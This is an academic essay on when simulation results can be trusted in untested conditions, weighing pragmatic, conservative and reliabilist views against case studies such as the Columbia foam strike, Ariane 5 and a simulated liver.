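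They generally prefer a false warning to a false sense of security, although they do not adopt the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule of always planning for the worst forecast. Their reason is what they call option value: money spent on prevention keeps possibilities open, including some whose worth nobody can yet estimate, while money for repairs is spent after the loss. Prevention often has other benefits too. Measures to protect the climate, for instance, may also make industry more efficient.

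A simple calculation shows how much this can achieve. Let $p$ be the probability of some harm, $D$ its cost, and $C$ the cost of preventing it. On average prevention is cheaper if

$$p>\frac{C}{D}$$

If the harm would cost a hundred times as much as preventing it, a probability of just over 1% is enough to justify prevention. So a simulation can justify a precaution even if most people would hesitate to believe its forecast. This is probably the most useful part of Hubig and Kaminski's proposal for anyone who has to act on a simulation of conditions that nobody has observed.

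But the calculation needs a value for $p$, which depends on how reliable the simulation is. Nobody has a good value for a creative simulation, so users can only follow the advice to keep options open. False warnings can also do more harm than false reassurance. If the simulated liver wrongly seems to work slowly, the doctor gives too little of the drug, and a patient with a serious infection may die. Hubig and Kaminski's sorting of mistakes by harm allows for such a case, but their general preference for warnings would lead to the wrong decision.

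### Recipes justified as means to an end

In *The Vindication of Computer Simulations*, the philosopher Nicolas Fillion makes a narrower proposal, which concerns only the calculation. He uses a distinction that Hans Reichenbach drew in 1949. People justify a statement by showing that it is true or probable, but they justify a rule by showing that it serves its purpose, which Reichenbach called vindication. A rule of logic, for example, serves its purpose if it always leads from true premises to true conclusions. Fillion regards a numerical method as a rule of this kind, for getting from equations to conclusions.

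Fillion rejects the idea that we should trust whatever has worked. He thinks Winsberg relies too much on the record of simulation techniques, because a poor method can have an excellent record if people have used it only on equations that shrink errors. Suppose a method adds an error of 0.01 at every step. If the equation halves any existing error at each step, the total never exceeds 0.02. If the equation doubles it, the total after ten steps is more than 10. Successful runs on the first equation would not warn the user about the second, because the equation kept the error small, not the method.

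Testing the program on solved problems does not fully remove this difficulty. Fillion quotes the mathematician Clifford Truesdell, who called the confidence people draw from such comparisons "merely emotional", since a problem may be unsolved precisely because its solution is quite unlike the known ones. Fillion thinks the comparisons can be worth more, but only when combined with a systematic error analysis.

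He prefers to analyse the error directly, and especially to ask which problem the computer has solved exactly. Take the equation $ax=1$, where $a$ has been measured as 3.000, give or take 0.0005. A computer that returns 0.3333 has exactly solved the equation with $a$ equal to about 3.0003 instead of 3. Since 3.0003 is within the uncertainty of the measurement, 0.3333 could be the exact answer for the real system. A computer that returns 0.33 has solved the equation with $a$ equal to about 3.03, which the measurement rules out. Numerical analysts call the change from 3 to 3.0003 the backward error, and they can put limits on it for far larger problems. Fillion notes that with a big system of equations, the changes might be smaller than one part in a hundred million, while the inputs are known to only four digits.

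The same method works for a simulated orbit. The user puts the computed path back into Newton's equations, and they do not quite balance. The difference is the small extra acceleration that would have made the path an exact solution. If that acceleration is smaller than the pull of a distant planet the user has left out, there is little point in computing more accurately.

Fillion's standard is pragmatic in that it depends on the modelling context. For example, the error in 0.3333 would be too large if someone had measured $a$ to eight digits. But a user can apply the standard before there has been any practical success, which makes it much better suited to untested conditions than a track record.

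Backward error analysis has two limits. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting each other, a computed path with a tiny backward error can still end in the wrong place. The method also does not test the equations themselves, so it cannot reveal anything the liver model omits.

### Trust in the modellers

Some philosophers base trust in simulations on the people who work with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Hubig and Kaminski among them, although most of their chapter is about results and the handling of error. It also attributes to Michael Resch and colleagues the view that we should trust simulations largely because of people's skill in interpreting them. Resch, Kaminski and Gehring (2017) are more cautious in their introduction to *The Science and Art of Simulation I*. They call simulation an art in the sense of a craft, and regard making decisions from its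 results as a further skill. They also reject the common assumption that a more detailed simulation is automatically more useful for decisions, so someone has to judge what a given simulation is good for.

Skill of this kind can help even where there are no observations. Fillion gives the example of a spring that is slightly stiffer than usual when stretched far:

$$\ddot x+x+\varepsilon x^3=0$$

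Here $x$ is the displacement of a weight on the spring and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The weight starts at rest at $x=1$. A standard approximation method gives a solution containing the term $-\tfrac38\,\varepsilon\,t\sin t$, where $t$ is time. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this term swings to more than seven times the starting displacement by $t=200$. An experienced physicist would reject the solution without measuring anything, because a spring with no friction or outside push cannot gain energy. But Fillion points out that intuition is much better at rejecting bad results than at confirming good ones, and that a result can look physically sensible and still be wrong.

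Experts in one field can also miss basic facts in another. In 1994 a medical journal published "Tai's mathematical model", a formula for the area under a graph of a patient's blood sugar. It was the trapezoidal rule, which mathematicians already knew in Newton's time. Neither the author nor the reviewers seem to have noticed. The author had tested the formula against a cruder method, counting squares on graph paper, and claimed that the formula was more accurate than its rivals. Fillion shows that the main error of one rival, which uses the height of the curve at the middle of each interval, is only half as large as that of the trapezoidal rule. Experience in the right field does not rule out mistakes either, as the mistyped values in Schappals and colleagues' comparison showed.

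*Facets of Trust in Simulation Studies* (Harper, Mustafee and Yearworth, 2020) describes trust as something that develops between the client, the modeller and the model throughout a project, and that affects whether the client acts on the results. A client may well trust a pleasant and confident modeller more than a better one. Symons and Alvarado object that trust in experts needs further reasons to differ from faith in an oracle. The modellers' record can be such a reason if they regularly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Many years of experience without such feedback are a much weaker reason for trust.

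## The objection that practical success is silent about untested territory

Someone who simulates a dose that no patient has taken, or a landing that no pilot has made, cannot check the result the next day, as a weather forecaster can. If people trust simulations because they succeed in practice, it is unclear why anyone should trust one in cases like these. Step by step, the objection is:

1. On the pragmatic view, a record of success is what gives people grounds to trust a simulation.
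2. In untested territory, a simulation has no record.
3. So the pragmatic view either gives no grounds for trust there or borrows a record from other conditions.
4. A borrowed record gives grounds for trust only if there is some reason to expect success to carry over.
5. Success alone does not supply that reason.
6. Therefore success alone gives no grounds for trusting a simulation in untested territory.

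Another complaint is that people who judge simulations on tasks where they can see success may neglect whether simulations are reliable where they cannot see it. Imbert (2019) describes a general mistake of this kind, the streetlight fallacy, named after the drunkard who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because searching is easiest there.

The argument is a reconstruction, but several parts come from named authors. Hubig and Kaminski roughly hold the first premise and concede that a simulation's accuracy in one area may not persist in another. Oreskes and her co-authors go further in their abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, and call the predictive value of models "always open to question". The reconstruction adds the general claim that success alone cannot show that success will carry over, as well as the complaint about attention. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements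 and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, also reject the pragmatic view, but mainly for a different reason, which they illustrate with an imaginary oracle.

### How much a record can show

The conclusion is slightly too strong, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a user initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the simulation is accurate in both the old and the new conditions, a 20% chance that it is accurate only in the old ones, and a 60% chance that it is accurate in neither. If the simulation is accurate in the old conditions, it has a 95% chance of passing each test there. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance.

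| Tests passed in the old conditions | Accurate in both | Accurate only in the old | Accurate in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | less than 0.001% |

The record does help, because it almost rules out the possibility that the simulation is bad everywhere. The probability that it will work in the new conditions rises from 20% to 50%. But it then stays there, even after a million more tests, because the two remaining possibilities predict the same results in the old conditions. The limit is

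$$\frac{P(\text{both})}{P(\text{both})+P(\text{old only})}$$

where both probabilities are the ones the user started with. A user who started with 36% and 4% could reach 90%. So success has something to contribute, but how much depends on a prior judgement about whether the new conditions differ in a way that matters. The user has to base that judgement on something else, such as knowing how the simulation works.

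### A record borrowed from small debris

In January 2003, 81 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which calculates how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Crater is a fitted formula and does not follow the impact step by step, but its users faced the same problem as the users of a simulation. The formula is

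$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

where $p$ is the depth, $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and $V$ is its speed straight into the tile. $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density.

Engineers had tested the formula by firing projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Nobody had tested anything that large because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle. The thinnest cylinder tested was about three eighths of an inch thick and three inches long, while the Columbia analysis used one six inches thick and twenty inches long. At the same speed and with the same materials, the formula predicts a hole about eleven times deeper for the larger cylinder,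 and no test had checked whether depth increases this way.

In the small tests, Crater had predicted more damage than the engineers found, so they called it "conservative". For Columbia, it predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated damage before and partly because the formula leaves out a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

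Their appeal to past overestimates relied on tests of small pieces, and nothing showed that the results would carry over to large ones. The tests were equally consistent with a formula that overestimates at every size and one that overestimates only for small pieces. The dense layer was a better kind of reason because it might actually stop the foam, though no test with large debris had shown whether it would. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Crater's precision is unknown outside the tested limits.

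The accident did not settle whether Crater was right about the tiles, because the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon. The engineers had a similar formula for this edge, fitted in 1984 to tests with ice. It indicated that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the paths they calculated for the foam reached the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not break through. But the block was so large that it weighed about twenty times as much as the ice projectile in the tests.

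Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. In July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a panel from another shuttle's wing at 237 metres per second. It made a hole of 40 by 40 centimetres, which surprised the testers, as Warwick reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The panel had only cracked in an earlier test, in which just a corner of the block hit it.

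A pragmatist can fairly say that the engineers misused the formula, because the debris was 400 times larger than the test pieces and so violated Hubig and Kaminski's condition that other things must be equal. But a pragmatist who says this accepts the first half of the dilemma, that the formula's record gave the engineers almost no grounds for trusting it for a piece of foam this size.

### The mechanical oracle

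Symons and Alvarado examine the pragmatic view through the opposite case, in which the record of success is perfect. They imagine a civilisation that relies on black boxes with blinking lights to predict and control its surroundings. Nobody remembers where the boxes came from. People were wary of them at first, but those who trusted them did better than the rest, and eventually almost everyone consulted them.

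The boxes answer questions about hurricanes, epidemics and the economy, and they rarely make a serious mistake, but they don't explain how they work. Their users know nothing about the software or the people who wrote it. They assume that the boxes obey the laws of physics and the principles of computation, but only because they assume this about everything. In time, they come to think it unethical to make an important decision without asking a box.

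Symons and Alvarado argue that scientists do not use simulations in this way, and should not. In their view, the users of the boxes are successful but are not doing science, because a scientist would want to know why the boxes work so well. They argue that pragmatists cannot explain what is missing if success is measured by predictive power, since the boxes already have as much of it as possible. A pragmatist would even have to prefer the boxes to the best current science, since scientists have had to abandon many theories that once seemed successful. The philosopher W. V. Quine accepted a similar consequence when he granted that he would have to count a clairvoyant's predictions as science if they kept coming true.

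The oracle has a perfect record, so it cannot show what is wrong with trusting a simulation that has no record. It tests whether even a complete record would be enough. As an argument about belief, it is not very convincing. If the boxes have been right about hurricanes for two hundred years, the people of a coastal town have excellent evidence that the next warning is right. Their lack of understanding of hurricanes is a real loss, but they still have a reason to leave town.

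The assumption that the boxes have all possible predictive power also matters a great deal, because such boxes would answer every new question correctly and so have no untested territory. Users of a real simulation have only a limited record of its performance, so even a pragmatist who cares only about success has a reason to look inside it. Hubig and Kaminski describe users doing something like this when reasoning back from a good or bad result to its likely cause.

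The story becomes a better objection if the boxes have been right about every hurricane so far and the town now asks about one over an ocean much warmer than any on record. A box might contain a model of moving air and water, which could well work for a warmer ocean, or a long table of past storms, which would be little use. Both would have produced the same record, so users who cannot look inside cannot tell which one they have. Understanding how a simulation works is therefore most useful for cases beyond those in its record.

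### Reasons to use a simulation and reasons to believe it

Symons and Alvarado support their case with a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. An epistemic reason for a belief makes the belief more likely to be true, while a practical reason makes it useful or necessary to accept the belief regardless of whether it is true. Someone held at gunpoint has a good practical reason to accept whatever the attacker says, but no epistemic one. Dretske warns that people can show that a practice meets a need without showing that the beliefs it produces are true.

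A hospital might use a simulated liver to predict drug levels because it is fast and cheap and there is nothing better. None of these reasons makes its predictions more likely to be right. Similarly, a 1% chance of harm can justify a precaution, even though people should still think the forecast of harm is probably wrong.

The distinction between epistemic and practical reasons is sound, but success can provide epistemic reasons too. If doctors measure the level of a drug in a hundred patients and find it close to the simulated level each time, they have an epistemic reason to trust the simulation for similar patients. If the patients merely recover, and would have recovered on almost any dose, the doctors have learned very little about the simulation's accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Symons and Alvarado accept that both kinds of reason exist and think that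 the epistemic reasons explain the practical ones. That is plausible for the hospital, since it would have little practical reason to use the liver simulation if the results were mostly wrong.

Symons and Alvarado also object that pragmatists describe how engineers work when they should be asking whether engineers ought to work that way. Even if engineers do solve one measurement problem after another and trust whatever has worked, that does not justify the practice. Symons and Alvarado compare this with the enthusiasm for Big Data, whose defenders pointed to successful practice and concluded that many fields no longer needed theory. Hubig and Kaminski can reply that they offer a theory of truth to justify the practice. But the criticism applies to anyone who thinks that widespread use of a simulation is enough to show that it is reliable.

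Symons and Alvarado grant that experts often know more than they can explain, just as a cyclist can ride to work without being able to say how to stay upright. But we can recognise the cyclist's skill because we see her arrive, and in untested territory there is no comparable way to check whether a modeller's results are correct.

### What the critics want instead

Symons and Alvarado argue, against the pragmatic view, that trust in simulations should be based on empirical evidence, established theory and good engineering practice. Without these, they say, a simulation "risks becoming little more than speculation". They call this position conservative because it holds scientists to stricter rules than people follow in everyday life.

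A longer statement of theirs, quoted in the essay *On the simulation pipeline and its consequences*, adds well-curated data to the list and limits the demand to cases that call for a high level of trust. Simulations that do not meet the standard may still be a source of ideas, but they should not guide decisions that risk serious harm or expense. Their examples include judging life-critical systems and untried medical procedures.

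Horner and Symons apply the engineering part to public policy. In their view, relying on a simulation requires that people have followed the best available software practices throughout, from funding and specification to maintenance. They compare the importance of these practices to that of good experimental methods in other sciences.

Predictive success still counts under this standard, because it is one kind of empirical evidence. Symons and Alvarado want it to come about in the right way, for instance because the program follows the laws of physics and its developers can find and assess its errors. They therefore disagree with the pragmatists about whether success is enough, which is a narrower disagreement than it seems from the oracle case.

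### What a pragmatist can answer

Pragmatists can say that users can move into untested territory in small steps, checking each result before taking the next. This can work well for the pendulum with a one-metre rod. Suppose someone measures its period at release angles 10° apart and predicts each new period by assuming that it will grow by as much as it did over the previous 10°. The prediction for 90° is only 0.6% too short, while the small-angle formula's is 15% too short.

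At 170° the same method gives a period that is 8% too short. The last step, to 180°, fails completely, because the method predicts 5.8 seconds while the true period grows without limit. Small steps work while the behaviour changes slowly, and a careful user would see from the growing errors that it was starting to change faster. The engineers who tested Crater could have followed this advice by doubling the volume about nine times, from 3 cubic inches to the size of Columbia's foam. The test in July showed that a block of that size could be fired.

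This is good advice, but it works by turning untested territory into tested territory. It gives no reason to trust a result several steps ahead, and often nobody can test the steps in between. An engineer who wants to know whether buried nuclear waste will stay in place for ten thousand years cannot check the first thousand before deciding, and an epidemiologist cannot run part of an epidemic as a trial.

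Another reply is that a simulation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. This can help a lot in untested territory, because some purposes need only a rough limit on the error. If Crater had predicted a dent one tenth as deep as the tile, the engineers could have tolerated an error of several hundred percent. But it predicted a hole through the tile, so their decision depended on whether the formula overestimated at that size, and by how much. They could not work that out from the purpose of the simulation.

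Pragmatists can also point out that their rivals extrapolate. Physicists have tested Newton's laws only on the bodies they have observed, and logic does not guarantee that the next three stars will obey them. Critics therefore cannot fairly demand certainty only from the pragmatic view. But some extrapolations are much safer than others. Newton's laws have succeeded with planets, tides, falling stones and spacecraft, and physicists know that they fail at very high speeds and in very strong gravity. A formula fitted to small pieces of ice is far more likely than such laws to hold only in the conditions where people have checked it. In the calculation with three possibilities, a theory like Newton's raises the limit that a record can reach.

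One reply is that the critics' own standard also depends on practical success. People value code reviews and systematic testing because programs built with them fail less often, and they value theories partly for their successful predictions. If success cannot justify trust in a simulation, it is hard to see how it can justify trust in the methods that Symons and Alvarado recommend.

This reply shows that critics cannot treat success as merely practical, but not that a simulation's own record is enough. A well-established theory or testing method has a record covering many more kinds of problem than a single program's, and people usually know something about why it works. A pragmatist who relies on this larger record, and on explanations of when it applies, has accepted most of what the critics want. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call this position pragmatism.

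### Trusting a method that nobody can follow

Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) gives the pragmatists some support from an unusually hard case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The telescopes collect so little of the available signal that very different images would fit the data, so the programs that produce the images have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. Astronomers may soon use machine learning for this because data arrive faster than they can analyse them. For example, the team published an image in 2024 from observations it made in 2018.

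Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that such a program is reliable without knowing how it works. They require that other methods independently check its results and that the claim of reliability cover only a specified range of conditions. They think that if this is possible for objects so distant and extreme, it should be possible in many easier cases.

Their optimism covers only some untested cases. The telescopes have received radio waves from these black holes, so a badly wrong image can conflict with data, but there are no such data for a system that nobody has observed. Doboszewski and Elder are also more cautious about simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They argue that modellers do not understand these simulations well enough, and that this limits how astronomers could safely use machine-learning programs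 that depend on them. So even this defence relies on independent checks as well as past success. The checks provide the kind of reason for extending that success to new cases that the missing-record argument requires.

### Can anyone meet the critics' standard in untested territory?

The engineering part of the standard is the easiest to meet, since nobody needs observations of the target system to test code. In a 2016 paper listed on PhilArchive, Julian Newman argues that simulations are opaque to users mainly because developers neglect good software practice, not because of human limitations. If so, developers could remove much of this opacity before anyone had measured the target system. But well-written code does little to show that the model is right.

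| Case | Established theory | Evidence from other conditions | Checks on the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars over a short time | Newton's laws | Planets and pairs of stars | More digits and shorter steps |
| A patient's dose from the simulated liver | Partial: several values come from fitting | Mice and an isolated liver | Comparison of finer and coarser versions |
| Households in Schelling's model | None as secure as Newton's | Segregated cities, which other rules could also produce | A second programmer can rewrite it |
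| Crater and Columbia's foam | Weak: a fitted formula | Debris of up to 3 cubic inches | Simple arithmetic |

Users can check the calculation in all four cases, yet they have good reason to believe only the result for the stars. The cases differ in how much theory and evidence users can bring from elsewhere.

The demand for empirical evidence is the difficult part. If it means observing the target system in the conditions of interest, nobody can meet it in untested territory, and the standard would ban relying on simulations there, including those of stars as well as foam. If evidence from other conditions counts, people can meet the standard to different degrees, but they must judge whether that evidence applies to the new conditions, which is the same problem the critics find in the pragmatic view. The critics are better equipped for it because they can use theory to identify which differences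 between the old and new conditions matter. But Symons and Alvarado give no rule for how much to trust a simulation when the theory is good and the evidence is thin, and they admit that their criteria are difficult to follow in practice.

Their advice not to base risky decisions on weakly supported simulations also overlooks that people sometimes have to make the decision anyway. A doctor treating a patient whose liver is failing has to choose a dose, and the usual one may be based on patients with healthy livers. A simulation can be worth consulting in that situation without being highly trustworthy, as long as it is less likely to mislead the doctor than the alternative. The doctor needs evidence about both to judge this.

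## Default trust and reliabilism

Symons and Alvarado demand theory, evidence and good engineering, and they are also arguing against philosophers who think users can start to trust simulations on much less. Some of these philosophers hold that people have a default right to rely on certain sources, including simulations. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a process that is usually right produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Both views respond to epistemic opacity. If users had to check every step of a large simulation before believing its result, they could hardly ever believe it.

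### A right to trust without evidence

The idea of a default right comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. As Alvarado explains in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (2020), Burge concluded in 1993 that people may accept what others present to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Burge calls this right an entitlement, and people can have it without evidence. A child learning to speak, for example, cannot first collect evidence that its parents tell the truth. A good reason for doubt removes the entitlement. A driver with a green light is entitled to expect the car on the other road to stop, but loses that entitlement after seeing the car swerve.

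According to Burge, a mathematician working through a long proof relies on memory for the earlier lines, but memory adds no new reason to believe the conclusion. Burge calls anything that passes on a claim in this way a transparent conveyer. Someone who says that Pythagoras's theorem must be right because Pythagoras was a great authority is not a transparent conveyer, because an appeal to authority is a different kind of reason from a proof. In 1998 Burge applied the idea to computer-assisted proofs.

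Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended the idea of default trust to simulations in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a simulation's output is warranted through a chain of warrants from the experts who built the simulation, its methods and the mathematics behind those methods. They also think people who refused this kind of trust would have to give up most of what they learn from books and one another.

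Claus Beisbart's 2017 version is more careful. As Alvarado describes it, Beisbart divides the work into inferences from the target system to a mathematical model, from that model to a version for the computer, from that version to a single run, and from a single run to repeated runs. Users can take each step without re-examining the earlier ones, provided that errors are absent or small enough. They are justified in believing the result if they are justified in believing the equations and in thinking that the simulation works as intended.

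A simulation of three stars over a short time meets these conditions well. But a result that depends on several well-supported steps can be less well supported than any one of them. Suppose a user is 95% sure of each of Beisbart's four steps. If the possible faults are independent, the probability that all four steps are sound is $0.95^4$, or about 81%. In untested cases, users are often much less sure of the step from the target system to the model, and care in the later steps cannot make up for that.

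### What happens to the mathematics on the way

Symons and Alvarado reply that the warrant for trusting the mathematics and the experts behind a simulation does not automatically carry over to the simulation itself. We trust people to do mathematics well because they have shown that they can, not just because mathematics is trustworthy, and we should hold machines to the same standard.

Alvarado lists several places where something other than mathematics enters a simulation. Modellers choose a method of discretisation partly for how little computation it needs. The computer rounds its results. Programmers translate the formulas into code, often in their own way, and fix mistakes with patches that introduce new ones. Code also grows for reasons unrelated to its task. The Unix command "true", which does nothing except report success, was an empty file in 1979 and nearly 23,000 bytes long by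 2012. Users who trust the output therefore rely on engineering as well as mathematics, and they need evidence about the engineering.

This criticism goes too far if it implies that any change to the mathematics destroys its warrant, because numerical analysts can often put bounds on the change, as in Fillion's error analysis. But once they have done so, users rely on that analysis rather than on a default right to trust.

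The comparison with expert testimony is weaker still. Horner and Symons point out that the people who build a simulation may not be expert software engineers, and that the simulation itself isn't an expert. Alvarado adds that treating it as one assumes the credentials that users are trying to establish. Trust in simulations also can't be a precondition of all inquiry, as trust in memory may be, because people knew a great deal before simulations existed.

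An entitlement also lapses when there is good reason for doubt, and the simple mistakes that experienced groups made in Schappals and colleagues' comparison may seem to be such a reason. For an old program doing familiar work, a defender could fairly answer that the mistakes raise only a general worry and are not a reason to doubt a particular result. In untested territory the doubt is more specific, because users know that the new conditions lie outside all the earlier tests.

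Default trust makes more sense for people who only hear about a simulation's results. Someone who hears a hurricane warning can reasonably leave town without studying the forecasters' model. The forecasters' testimony can pass on whatever good reasons they have for believing the forecast, but if they have none, the listener's trust does not create any.

### Justification by a reliable process

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) builds instead on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman later compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky good cup from an unreliable one does not.

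In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, the process is a simulation. A belief based on the results of a reliable simulation is justified, even if nobody has followed the computation step by step. The belief may be specific, such as that Arctic temperatures will rise, or general, such as that the results are accurate enough for their intended use.

On its own, this definition gives users no guidance about simulations of untested conditions. Suppose two teams simulate an air flow at a speed that nobody has tested. Their programs differ but have passed the same tests, and only one happens to be accurate at the new speed. By this definition, only the team using that program has a justified belief in its results, but neither team can tell whether its own belief is justified.

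Durán and Formanek therefore add a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks. Researchers who rely on a method of checking a simulation must be able to give reasons for thinking that the method is reliable. These reasons can form a long chain. A simulation of Schelling's chessboard, for example, needs random starting positions, so its users need grounds for trusting the random number generator, and then for trusting the tests of that generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

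### What is left of the four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They think these sources differ in strength but don't offer a way to measure the differences. They also don't systematically examine how well each one works where there are no observations.

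Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation strong because these methods rest on mathematics. Verification works almost as well in untested conditions, since it needs no observations of the target system, but validation is much harder there. They cite the engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, who include three tasks in validation: measuring a model's accuracy against experiments, extending the model to the conditions of its intended use, and deciding whether its estimated accuracy there is good enough. If there are no experiments near those conditions, validation depends almost entirely on the second task.

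Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with a comparison of two epidemic simulations by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. One represented the Italian population person by person, while the other divided the world into regions linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of people infected was 5% to 10% larger in the regional one. Durán and Formanek conclude that there is good reason to think the core structures of both simulations match the actual timing of the epidemic. That conclusion is too strong, because both simulations started from the same initial and boundary conditions, and if those were wrong, both could have put the peak at the wrong time. Researchers can make such comparisons without any observations, but agreement between two models does not reveal a process that both leave out.

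Much less of a simulation's track record applies when it is used on a new kind of problem. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. The record of a simulation's individual parts can still be useful. For example, a routine for solving sets of linear equations may work as well for a fast flow as for a slow one, if the numbers stay within the range it can handle.

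Expert knowledge is always available, but Durán and Formanek call it a rather weak source because it can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and often accept its results because the results fall within the range they expect. When the conditions are new, they base that range on experience of earlier conditions. Someone who had timed only small swings of a one-metre pendulum, at about 2 seconds each, might mistake the correct period of 4.89 seconds at 170° for a programming error.

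Durán and Formanek say that expert knowledge matters more than validation in climate science because data are scarce. They insist that this does not excuse weaker verification and validation. Still, users have to rely most on expert knowledge, one of the weakest sources of reliability, where they have the fewest observations to correct it.

### A hundred tests and the next case

Reliabilists think of reliability as a tendency to be right, so it is natural to estimate it from a program's success rate. Suppose a program has passed 100 tests without a failure. If it fails with probability $q$ on each test, the probability of 100 passes is $(1-q)^{100}$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

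$$(1-q)^{100}=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

A program with a failure rate above 3% would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in 100 tests. But this bound applies to the next case only if that case comes from the same population as the tests. If all 100 tests were slow flows and the next flow is faster than sound, the tests set no bound, because a program that fails on every fast flow could still pass all of them.

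A program can easily pass all its tests and still be unreliable in conditions they didn't cover. For example, when air moves at less than about 30% of the speed of sound, its density changes by less than 5%, so a program that treats the density as constant can pass every test at those speeds. At twice the speed of sound, the same program would be badly wrong for every flow against a blunt nose, because air that comes to rest there is about three times as dense as the air further ahead.

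Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and the estimated failure rate depends on which class the user chooses. Suppose the program passed all 100 tests, 90 on slow flows and ten on flows between half the speed of sound and the speed of sound. A new flow at twice the speed of sound belongs to each class in the table.

| Class | Tests passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
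|---|---|---|
| All air flows | 100 | 3% |
| Flows faster than half the speed of sound | 10 | 26% |
| Flows faster than sound | 0 | None |

The widest class has the highest success rate, but mostly because it contains so many slow flows. The narrowest class is the most relevant, but it contains no tests. The user cannot choose a class from the success rate alone and also needs to know whether speed makes a difference. Physicists know that it does, because fast flows compress the air and contain shocks.

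Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. Users must then decide what counts as similar. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing the range of cases in which to measure reliability.

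In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) treats reliability as a propensity, not merely a track record. He adopts William Alston's description of a reliable instrument as one that would usually give good results over "an appropriate range of cases". A propensity can exist before any test, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. But people know that an undropped glass is fragile because they know how glass behaves. Users likewise need to know something about how a simulation works before they can judge how reliable it would be in new conditions, and reliabilists had hoped to make much of that knowledge unnecessary.

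The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows that software with a good record in one class of cases can fail in another. As Durán recounts, engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software converted a value for the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently from Ariane 4, and its value was too large to convert. As a result, the rocket left its planned path and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

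The guidance software was not a simulation, but modellers reuse old code too. The value had stayed within the limit on every Ariane 4 flight, so those flights provided no evidence about how the software would handle larger values. An engineer who knew about the limit could have compared it with Ariane 5's planned flight path before the launch.

### Rare but serious errors

Durán discusses another problem, which Humphreys raised in a 2020 talk. A success rate counts all errors equally, although some are much worse than others. Suppose one program for choosing drug doses is slightly wrong for 5% of patients, who then need an extra blood test. Another is wrong for only 0.1% of patients but gives them ten times the correct dose. The second program has the better success rate, but a hospital should prefer the first.

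Humphreys argues that one serious error can justify withdrawing the judgement that a program is reliable, even if the error hardly changes the success rate. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then identifies the wrong person. Ordinary testing offers little protection against such rare errors. To be 95% confident that a program fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 tests without a failure.

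Durán replies that users don't always have to withdraw their judgement. If a serious error was a random accident in a single run, it need not count against the program. He proposes running the program again under similar conditions and treating the error as systematic if it recurs. This test is less useful for most simulations, because a deterministic program will repeat a coding mistake or a wrong equation every time. Recurrence rules out little besides a passing hardware fault. The test also assumes that someone has recognised the result as an error, which is difficult when nobody knows the right answer.

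Durán proposes "conditional reliability" to deal with errors that arise because conditions have changed. Evidence that a program is reliable carries over to a new context only if the methods and standards behind that evidence are reliable there too. Otherwise users should suspend judgement, as people who are good at recognising barns should do in fog. His main example is a face-detection program used on people wearing surgical masks.

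This part of Durán's answer bears most directly on simulation. The advice is sound, but Durán concedes a good deal in giving it, because it means that someone who has tested a program only on slow flows should suspend judgement about fast ones until other evidence shows that its methods work there.

Sometimes the assessors have overlooked a relevant factor. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Durán wants scientific debate to catch such omissions and, if necessary, to override other evidence of reliability. Debate can help modellers too, but the woman could object that the system was wrong about her, and modellers rarely get such a correction where a simulation is untested. Durán accepts that his conditions will probably not cover every case, though he suspects that Humphreys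 expects more than any theory of knowledge can offer.

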